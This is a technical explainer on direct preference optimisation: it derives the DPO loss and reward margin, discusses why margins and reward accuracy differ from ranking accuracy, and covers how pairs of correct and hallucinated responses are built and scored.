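# Direct Preference Optimisation and the Reward Margin Between Correct and Hallucinated Responses

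## Background: finetuning a language model on pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for finetuning a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the usual way of fitting a model to people's judgements. Developers have since used DPO to reduce factual errors as well as to improve style and helpfulness. To reduce factual errors, they pair a correct answer, which is preferred, with a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. The training loss depends on a single number per pair, the reward margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response relative to a frozen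 copy of the starting model.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response is the product of these one-step probabilities. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and $\pi$ for the model, which the literature calls a policy when it treats the model as a probability distribution over responses. Then

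$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. Such products shrink quickly. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$.

For that reason researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) set out in *Foundations of Large Language Models*:

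$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The natural logarithms of the three token probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11. They add up to −2.41 nats, the logarithm of 0.09. No term can be above zero, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality.

The sum also shows which tokens make a correct and a false answer differ in log-probability. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have identical terms before the city. If each city is one token and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.3 and Sydney 0.6, the false sentence's log-probability is 0.69 nats higher, entirely because of the city token.

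The log-ratio, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, compares two models on one response. It is positive when the policy $\pi$ gives the response a higher probability than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and it is also a sum over tokens.

### Supervised finetuning and the reference model

Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a base model, which predicts the next token and does little else. Faced with a question, it may continue with more questions, since text often runs that way; *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, puts it that a base model continues its user instead of answering. Supervised finetuning corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them by minimising

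$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

over the tokens of each response. This is the pretraining objective again, on a far smaller dataset. Xiao and Zhu put the usual amount at tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, sometimes fewer if their quality is high, against billions or trillions of tokens in pretraining.

A dataset for imitation contains only responses to copy, so it does not show the model which factual errors to avoid. Raising the probability of "Canberra" must lower the total probability of the other continuations, because probabilities sum to one, but the loss does not target "Sydney" specifically. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may well want a model to learn that the misconception exists, but they do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers.

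The finetuned model is the starting point for preference training, and a frozen copy of it is the reference model. Since the two are identical at the start, every log-ratio begins at zero, and any later value comes from preference training alone. The choice also makes statistical sense because, in the standard procedure, the pairs are sampled from the finetuned model, so the comparisons give information about the kind of text it produces. When developers use existing pairs and cannot get the model that generated them, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first finetuning a stand-in on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

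### Preferences as differences in reward

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. To learn from such comparisons one needs a rule that connects them to a numerical score, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two scores as follows:

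$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

| Reward of first response minus reward of second | Probability that the first wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1 to 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | even |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
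| 2.2 | 0.90 | 9 to 1 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 99 to 1 |

The predicted probability that labellers prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both answers to a prompt are good or both are bad. For factual pairs, this means that the fitted rewards rank a correct answer above a false one, but no reward value indicates that an answer is true. The probability also approaches 1 without reaching it, so if labellers prefer the correct answer every time, no finite difference in reward matches their behaviour exactly, and a larger difference always fits slightly better.

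### The older route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the Bradley–Terry model in the first of two steps. Developers sample two responses per prompt from the finetuned model and ask people to choose. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen response the higher score. It usually starts as a copy of the finetuned language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and its loss is

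$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one. A pair that the reward model scores equally costs 0.69; a pair that it orders correctly with a difference of 2.2 costs about 0.1.

In the second step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those with high scores. Left to itself, this process drifts. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and a policy that moves far enough away can find responses with high scores and no merit. Rafailov and colleagues add a second danger, that the policy collapses onto a few high-scoring answers and loses its variety. The objective therefore includes a penalty for leaving the reference model:

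$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses to prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as an expected log-ratio, which comes to a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by the policy's probability of writing it:

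$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It is averaged over responses that the policy produces, so a response that the policy almost never writes contributes almost nothing, however much its probability has changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence.

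A simple example shows the trade-off between increasing reward and staying close to the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a correct one with reward 1 and a hallucinated one with reward 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. The table gives the value of the objective as the policy assigns more probability to the correct response.

| Policy's probability of the correct answer | KL divergence (nats) | Objective with β = 1 | Objective with β = 0.1 |
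|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.93 |

The facts are the same in both columns. With β = 1, the best policy still hallucinates about 27 per cent of the time, because reducing this further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. With β = 0.1, the best policy almost never hallucinates.

This route takes a lot of compute. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate the objective directly. They need an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which draws fresh samples from the policy throughout training, and they have to run several large networks at once. DPO starts from the same objective and the same pairs but reduces the problem to a classification loss on the policy's log-ratios, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

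### Two meanings of hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any generated passage that the input document does not support, even if the passage is true. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor rules out. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to include false statements about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it in this later sense, for "plausible yet incorrect statements", and argue that hallucinations persist because training and evaluation reward guessing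 over admitting uncertainty.

A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), calls the two kinds factuality and faithfulness hallucination. In Liu and colleagues' example of the first, an answer gets a fact about the world wrong by naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. In their example of the second, a summary contradicts its source by saying that a company "exceeded analyst expectations" when the article reported that it missed them.

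The two standards can conflict. If a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives, it might reply that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who measures hallucination must first state what counts as the truth for the task, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. They would also mark a claim that nobody can check as unknown, whereas the summarisation tradition would count it as a hallucination. In preference training, whoever labels the pairs has to settle what counts as the truth before training starts, and the loss cannot correct that choice.

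A correct and a hallucinated answer to the same prompt make a natural training pair. Both are fluent and may share most of their wording, so the main difference between them can be the claim itself. A labeller who has the right answer or the source document can choose between them without relying on taste. The pair also includes an explicit example of text that the model should make less probable, which supervised finetuning lacks.

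### DPO beside reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

DPO spread quickly after 2023. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it or a variant. Since then, much of the effort in training has gone to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or code passes its tests. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, still describes DPO as one of the three typical components of a modern training recipe, along with supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning.

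The Allen Institute for AI and its partners trained their Olmo 3 Think models with supervised finetuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and published scores after each stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning gained more when it followed DPO than when it came directly after supervised finetuning. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 after supervised finetuning, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, its score rose from 33.1 to 37.0 after DPO, then fell to 31.9 after reinforcement learning. The rise after DPO is well outside the noise the team measured for this test, but it is weak evidence about factual pairs. According to Lambert, the preferred responses came from a large Qwen model and the dispreferred ones from a very small one,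 so they differed in much more than accuracy.

Other developers leave stages out or reorder them. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) learned from a larger teacher model, then had a single pass of DPO, followed by supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. In *Thomson* (2026), Chen, Parker and colleagues at Thomson Reuters dropped the separate supervised stage, which had damaged their model's general abilities, and added an imitation term to the DPO loss instead. They used DPO as a cheap preparation for reinforcement learning. One reason, directly relevant to hallucination, was that labelling happens once, before training, so a developer can use a slow and expensive judge that checks every claim against the source documents, which might cost too much inside a reinforcement learning loop. Their reinforcement learning stage also omitted the KL penalty, so DPO was the stage that held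 the model to a frozen reference.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that NVIDIA released without DPO, because reinforcement learning had done comparably well, but it also reports a side experiment with DPO. The experiment targeted a narrow kind of hallucination, in which the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, although its instructions declare none. After only 50 training steps, the rate of such calls on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 8.33 to 0.7 per cent, and accuracy rose from 65.15 to 69.19 per cent. The loss also included small imitation and KL terms, so these changes can't be attributed to the DPO term alone. An undeclared tool call is also much easier to detect than a false date in a fluent paragraph.

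## How the DPO loss defines a reward margin

The penalised objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback has an exact solution, in which each response's reward equals β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this equation to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy, and the reward margin is the quantity inside that loss.

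### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and a fixed reward function $r$. Write $\rho(y)$ for the policy's log-ratio on a response $y$. Since the KL divergence is the expected value of $\rho(y)$, both terms of the objective fit under one sum:

$$\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\rho(y)\big].$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$:

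$$-\beta \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over responses. Its values are positive, but they do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

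With this definition the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is lowest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. We get its probabilities by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling the results to sum to one.

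The formula matches the earlier example with two responses, where the rewards were 1 and 0, the reference probabilities were one half each, and β was 1. For these values, $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.86$, and the best probability for the correct answer is $1.36/1.86 = 0.73$. The objective at that probability is $\log 1.86 = 0.62$, the highest value in that column of the table.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but it was hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ responses of 200 tokens.

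### From the reward to the loss

DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$ by using the formula in the other direction. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of the best policy $\pi^*$ to the reference model. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of this log-ratio:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels:

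$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[\rho^*(y_w) - \rho^*(y_l)\big].$$

The probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ is the logistic function of the right-hand side. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, but a developer can put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and choose the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. With $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the trainable policy's log-ratio, this gives the DPO loss:

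$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss used to train the reward model in RLHF. It replaces the reward network's output with the response's implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model.

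Two more names are useful. The log-ratio gap $h$ is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the dispreferred one's, in nats. The reward margin $m$ is the difference between their implicit rewards, so

$$m = \beta h, \qquad \text{loss for one pair} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}).$$

Every log-ratio starts at zero, so every pair begins with a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model is frozen, so developers can compute its two values once, before training.

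This substitution does not restrict the preferences that the reward can express. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each set of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one of the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability. In the two-response example with β = 1, the rewards of 1 and 0 become implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62, which still differ by 1. The negative value means that the second answer is less probable than it was under the reference model, and does not measure whether the answer is false.

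If the correct and hallucinated responses share an opening, such as "The capital of Australia is", its contribution also cancels in the reward margin. Words after the city may contribute even if they are identical in both responses, because the model predicts them from different preceding text.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows how a training step changes the model. For one pair it is

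$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the dispreferred response's down. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so they can interfere, and the preferred response may become less probable even while the margin grows.

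The weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pair affects the update. It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.9 if the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly with a margin of −2.2, and falls to 0.1 at a margin of +2.2. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs with the lowest margins.

The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, the method would push every pair equally hard throughout training, and nothing would hold the policy near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method of this kind, unlikelihood training, which directly raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. On a summarisation task the model degenerated, and both printed samples soon repeat the word "when" dozens of times. The researchers attribute this to the unlimited push on the dispreferred response. A log-probability has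 no lower bound, so the unweighted objective can always improve by making that response less likely. Two samples are weak evidence of how often the collapse happens, but the team found the outputs meaningless enough to leave the method out of its summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

### What the original experiments found

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether such a simple loss could match reinforcement learning. They used three tasks and models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

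The second task was summarising Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary in 58 per cent of cases. On news articles, which neither method had seen in training, DPO beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time and PPO 26 per cent. In the third task, dialogue, DPO did about as well as drawing 128 responses from a finetuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method far too slow for ordinary use.

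These results made DPO a credible alternative to PPO, but they measure preference rather than accuracy. In one published dialogue sample, a user asked for help with an essay on the civil rights movement, and the DPO model wrote that African Americans "were then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States". GPT-4 still preferred this response to the dataset's own, which only asked what the user wanted to write about, because it said the DPO response gave more detailed information. Training on a pair labelled this way would have pushed the next model towards the false statement.

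### A worked example: Canberra and Sydney

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the preferred response is "Canberra", the dispreferred one is "Sydney", and β is 0.1. The reference model gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.60. After some training the policy gives them 0.45 and 0.40. The log-ratios are

$$\log \frac{0.45}{0.30} = 0.405 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log \frac{0.40}{0.60} = -0.405,$$

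so the log-ratio gap is 0.81 nats and the reward margin is 0.081. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.653. That is a small change in the loss, although the model's most probable answer has switched from the wrong city to the right one.

The table compares this case with two others. In case B the reference model assigns almost all the probability to Sydney, and in case C it already assigns Canberra a much higher probability than Sydney.

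| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: Canberra, Sydney | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.01, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.05 |
| After training: Canberra, Sydney | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.10 |
| Log-ratio gap (nats) | 0.81 | 1.73 | −0.81 |
| Reward margin at β = 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.173 | −0.081 |
| Loss (0.693 at the start) | 0.653 | 0.611 | 0.735 |
| Most probable answer after training | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |

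Case B has the largest margin and the lowest loss, but the model still answers Sydney, with a probability of 0.80. In case C the margin is negative and the loss has gone up, but the model still answers Canberra. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so A and B count as successes and C counts as a failure.

In case B, the odds of Canberra against Sydney were 1 to 90 under the reference model and are 1 to 16 after training. They have improved by a factor of 5.6, and the log-ratio gap is the logarithm of that factor, 1.73. The margin therefore measures change relative to the reference model. Which answer the model now favours also depends on the starting odds, so the margin can be positive while the model still favours the wrong answer, as it does here.

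### How often the correct order results

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies how often models rank responses correctly in this absolute sense after preference training. It defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the dispreferred one. This measure does not use the reference model.

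They also derived how low the loss on a pair must fall before the order is right. If the reference model ranks the pair wrongly by $c$ nats, the policy ranks it correctly exactly when

$$\text{loss} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

In case A, $c$ is $\log 2 = 0.69$ and the loss must fall to 0.659, which it does. In case B, $c$ is $\log 90 = 4.50$ and the loss must fall to 0.493, but it reached only 0.611. The same loss can therefore occur with a right answer on one pair and a wrong answer on another.

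A perfectly trained model would often get past this obstacle. Chen and colleagues show that, at the exact optimum, the odds of the preferred response equal the reference odds multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of labellers who prefer it. If 90 per cent of labellers choose Canberra and β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 3.5 billion, far more than the 90 that case B requires. If only 60 per cent choose Canberra, it is about 58, and Sydney remains the likelier answer even at the optimum.

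In practice, training does not come close to this. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run they present in detail, they sampled 1,000 training pairs. When held-out loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the sampled pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the growth in margin came from pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly. Released models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had the same weakness, with ranking accuracies below 60 per cent on a range of common preference datasets.

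Ranking accuracy is low partly because preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their total log-probability. On one dataset, adjusting for length raised Zephyr's ranking accuracy from 42 to 54 per cent. Most of this length effect disappears when two factual answers differ only in a name or a date, so the low figures may not apply to such pairs. Chen and colleagues also do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of overall quality. In their experiments it rose with the win rate early in training, but later it kept rising while the win rate fell.

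*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Llama 3 8B. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the model gave the preferred response the higher probability in 55.9 per cent of evaluation pairs. A better reference model helps only partly, since even one that had already been through another form of preference training ranked about 45 per cent of the training pairs wrongly.

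Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the gradient weight, an effect they call premature satisfaction. Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives the wrong response a log-probability 3 nats higher than the correct one, and training has cut that gap to 1 nat. The policy still gives a higher probability to the wrong response, but the margin is already 2 and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. At β = 0.1 the weight would still be 0.45, so the effect matters mainly for long responses, where the reference model's gap can be tens of nats. If the gap started at 50 nats, the weight at β = 0.1 would be below 0.01 by the time the two responses were equally likely.

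In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference model's odds but still favour the dispreferred response, as in Case B. They conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback no longer optimise the same objective when the reference model is bad enough. That seems too strong, because the derivation above holds whichever response $\pi^*$ favours, and in the example with 60 per cent agreement the two methods have the same optimum, which favours Sydney. Yang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can also produce a policy that favours the wrong response, but regard this as the proper trade-off between reward and KL penalty. Their analysis does establish that neither method guarantees the right order when the reference model is bad enough.

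### What a low loss does guarantee

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) call the quantity that the DPO loss optimises "contextual preference accuracy". It is the share of preference judgments that agree with the sign of the margin, with half credit for a margin of zero. A policy scores well if it has raised the odds of the response that people prefer, compared with the reference model. They state that the preferred response still need not be the likelier of the two, and that a high score does not by itself show that the model's own responses have improved.

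What they can prove is that a low enough loss implies a high score. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest loss that any predictor of preferences could achieve, and $P^*$ the highest possible accuracy. Then a model with loss $\mathcal{L}$ and accuracy $P$ satisfies

$$P^* - P \le \sqrt{2\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}.$$

If the loss is 0.02 above the minimum, the accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below its best value. The bound is loose, and it applies to the whole population of comparisons that the training pairs came from, so a low loss on the training pairs alone does not guarantee this accuracy.

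Some preferences also lie beyond the reach of any reward margin. DPO gives each response a single score and compares responses by subtracting scores. Write $f(y_1, y_2)$ for the difference between the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$. For any three responses to the same prompt,

$$f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1) = 0.$$

Preferences that run in a circle break this rule, but preferences with a sensible order can break it too. Suppose labellers know that Canberra is right, consider Sydney a better guess than Vienna, and click the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. In each of the three possible comparisons, the better answer then wins 90 per cent of the time. Those odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a score difference of 2.2. But if Canberra scores 2.2 more than Sydney, and Sydney 2.2 more than Vienna, then Canberra must score 4.4 more than Vienna. That difference predicts that Canberra beats Vienna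 98.8 per cent of the time instead of 90, so no set of three scores fits all three comparisons.

Wills and colleagues measure the size of such violations and show that a larger network cannot remove the error they cause. Under additional assumptions, they also prove a lower bound on the resulting excess loss. This limit matters most to developers who collect several graded answers per prompt. A dataset with one correct and one hallucinated response per prompt contains no such triangles.

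A restricted model can fail even when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which one parameter controls the probabilities of three responses, so that raising the first necessarily lowers the second. DPO moved the policy from equal probabilities to 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which put the responses in the wrong order and lowered the average true reward. When the data contained equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO raised the reward, so the outcome depended on which pairs were common. Large models are far less restricted, but they also share parameters between responses, and the example shows that this can do harm.

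### Reading a training log

Software for DPO reports these quantities during training. Developers usually call preferred responses "chosen" and dispreferred ones "rejected" in their tools. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, defines the quantities as follows.

| Name in the log | Definition | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| rewards/chosen | Average of β times the preferred response's log-ratio | Above zero: on average, these responses are more probable than under the reference model |
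| rewards/rejected | The same for the dispreferred response | Below zero: on average, these responses have become less probable |
| rewards/margins | Average difference between the two rewards | Above zero: on average, the odds have moved towards the preferred response |
| rewards/accuracies | Share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward | How widespread the movement is across pairs |
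| logps/chosen and logps/rejected | Average log-probabilities under the policy alone | The absolute level, with no comparison to the reference model |

The margin is best read alongside the two rewards. A margin of 0.5 can result from rewards of 0.4 and −0.1, or from rewards of −1.0 and −1.5, in which case the correct responses have also become less probable. A few pairs with very large margins can also raise the mean while most pairs barely change, which the reward accuracy helps to detect.

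A sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* lists a loss of 0.6838 after 50 steps, with a reward accuracy of 0.569 over 255 pairs, a chosen reward of 0.0536 and a rejected reward of 0.0322. The accuracy means that 145 pairs had positive margins. The example command sets β to 0.1, so dividing the rewards by 0.1 gives average log-ratios of 0.54 and 0.32 nats. On average, both chosen and rejected responses had become more probable, but the chosen ones had increased more.

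The margin in the same log is 0.0021, although the guide defines it as the average difference between the two rewards, which is 0.0215. The logged figure is about ten times smaller, as it would be if the software had multiplied by β twice. Of the two figures, only 0.0215 is consistent with the logged average loss of 0.684. An average margin of 0.0021 would require an average loss of at least 0.692, while an average margin of 0.0215 allows a loss as low as 0.682. This check is useful before comparing margins between programs, since some may report the gap in nats and others the gap multiplied by β.

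Reward accuracy is easy to misread. A newer page, Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, describes it as "how often the model prefers the chosen response". But in case B above, the reward accuracy is 100 per cent and the model prefers Sydney by 16 to 1. Neither company's list of logged metrics includes ranking accuracy, and the average log-probabilities don't show how many individual pairs are in the right order. Measuring ranking accuracy requires comparing $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ with $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ for each pair, preferably on questions held out from training. For the training pairs, this takes almost no extra compute because the loss calculation already produces both values.

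## Making pairs of correct and hallucinated responses

The DPO loss depends on which response is labelled as preferred, but not on why. The meaning of a growing margin therefore depends on how developers built the pairs. They build pairs of correct and hallucinated responses in three main ways.

| How developers build the pair | What a growing margin indicates if the labels are right |
|---|---|
| Sample several responses and prefer the one with the larger share of true claims | A shift towards the more accurate response as a whole, though single sentences may have moved the wrong way |
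| Put an error into a correct response, or correct an error in a faulty one | A shift away from that particular error |
| Prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer | A shift towards abstaining, which may also make the right answer less likely |

### Scoring sampled responses by their claims

Checking facts by hand is slow and expensive, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues built their pairs without human labels in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They sampled several responses from a language model for each prompt, such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft". GPT-3.5 then split every response into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. The team scored these claims in two alternative ways.

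- **Against a source.** A small model trained for fact-checking decided whether the relevant Wikipedia article supported each claim. The response's score was the share of supported claims. This procedure is called FActScore.
- **By the model's own consistency.** GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A language model answered the question 20 times, and the team grouped the answers that matched. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, and the response's score was the average over its claims.

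Any two responses to the same prompt made a training pair if their scores differed. Ten biographies of each of 296 people gave at most 13,320 pairs, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions gave at most 13,500. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data. The counts are averages per response.

| Model | Biographies: correct and incorrect claims | Share correct | Medical answers: correct and incorrect claims | Share correct |
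|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 12.2 and 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 and 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat (ordinary human preferences) | 19.0 and 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 and 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 and 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 and 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, pairs scored by consistency | 11.3 and 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 and 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training with the Wikipedia scores reduced the error rate in biographies from 29.9 to 10.5 per cent, and the responses also contained more correct claims. The team had used FActScore both to label the pairs and to grade the results, so they asked people to check responses from an older model, Llama 1 7B, before and after the same training. The checkers found that accuracy rose from 58 to 85 per cent on biographies and from 66 to 84 per cent on medical questions. The medical gain was 27 percentage points by FActScore and 18 by the human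 count, so the automatic figure exaggerated a real improvement.

The consistency score gives every claim about the same question the same score, whether or not the claim is correct. Suppose the model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 20 times and says Sydney 12 times, Canberra 6 times and Melbourne twice. The largest group holds 60 per cent of the answers, so a claim about the capital scores 0.6 whether it names Sydney or Canberra. A misconception the model repeats every time gets a perfect score. Pairs built this way favour responses that keep to subjects on which the model's answers agree. That fits the last row of the table, where the incorrect claims in biographies fell by more than half and the correct ones fell slightly too.

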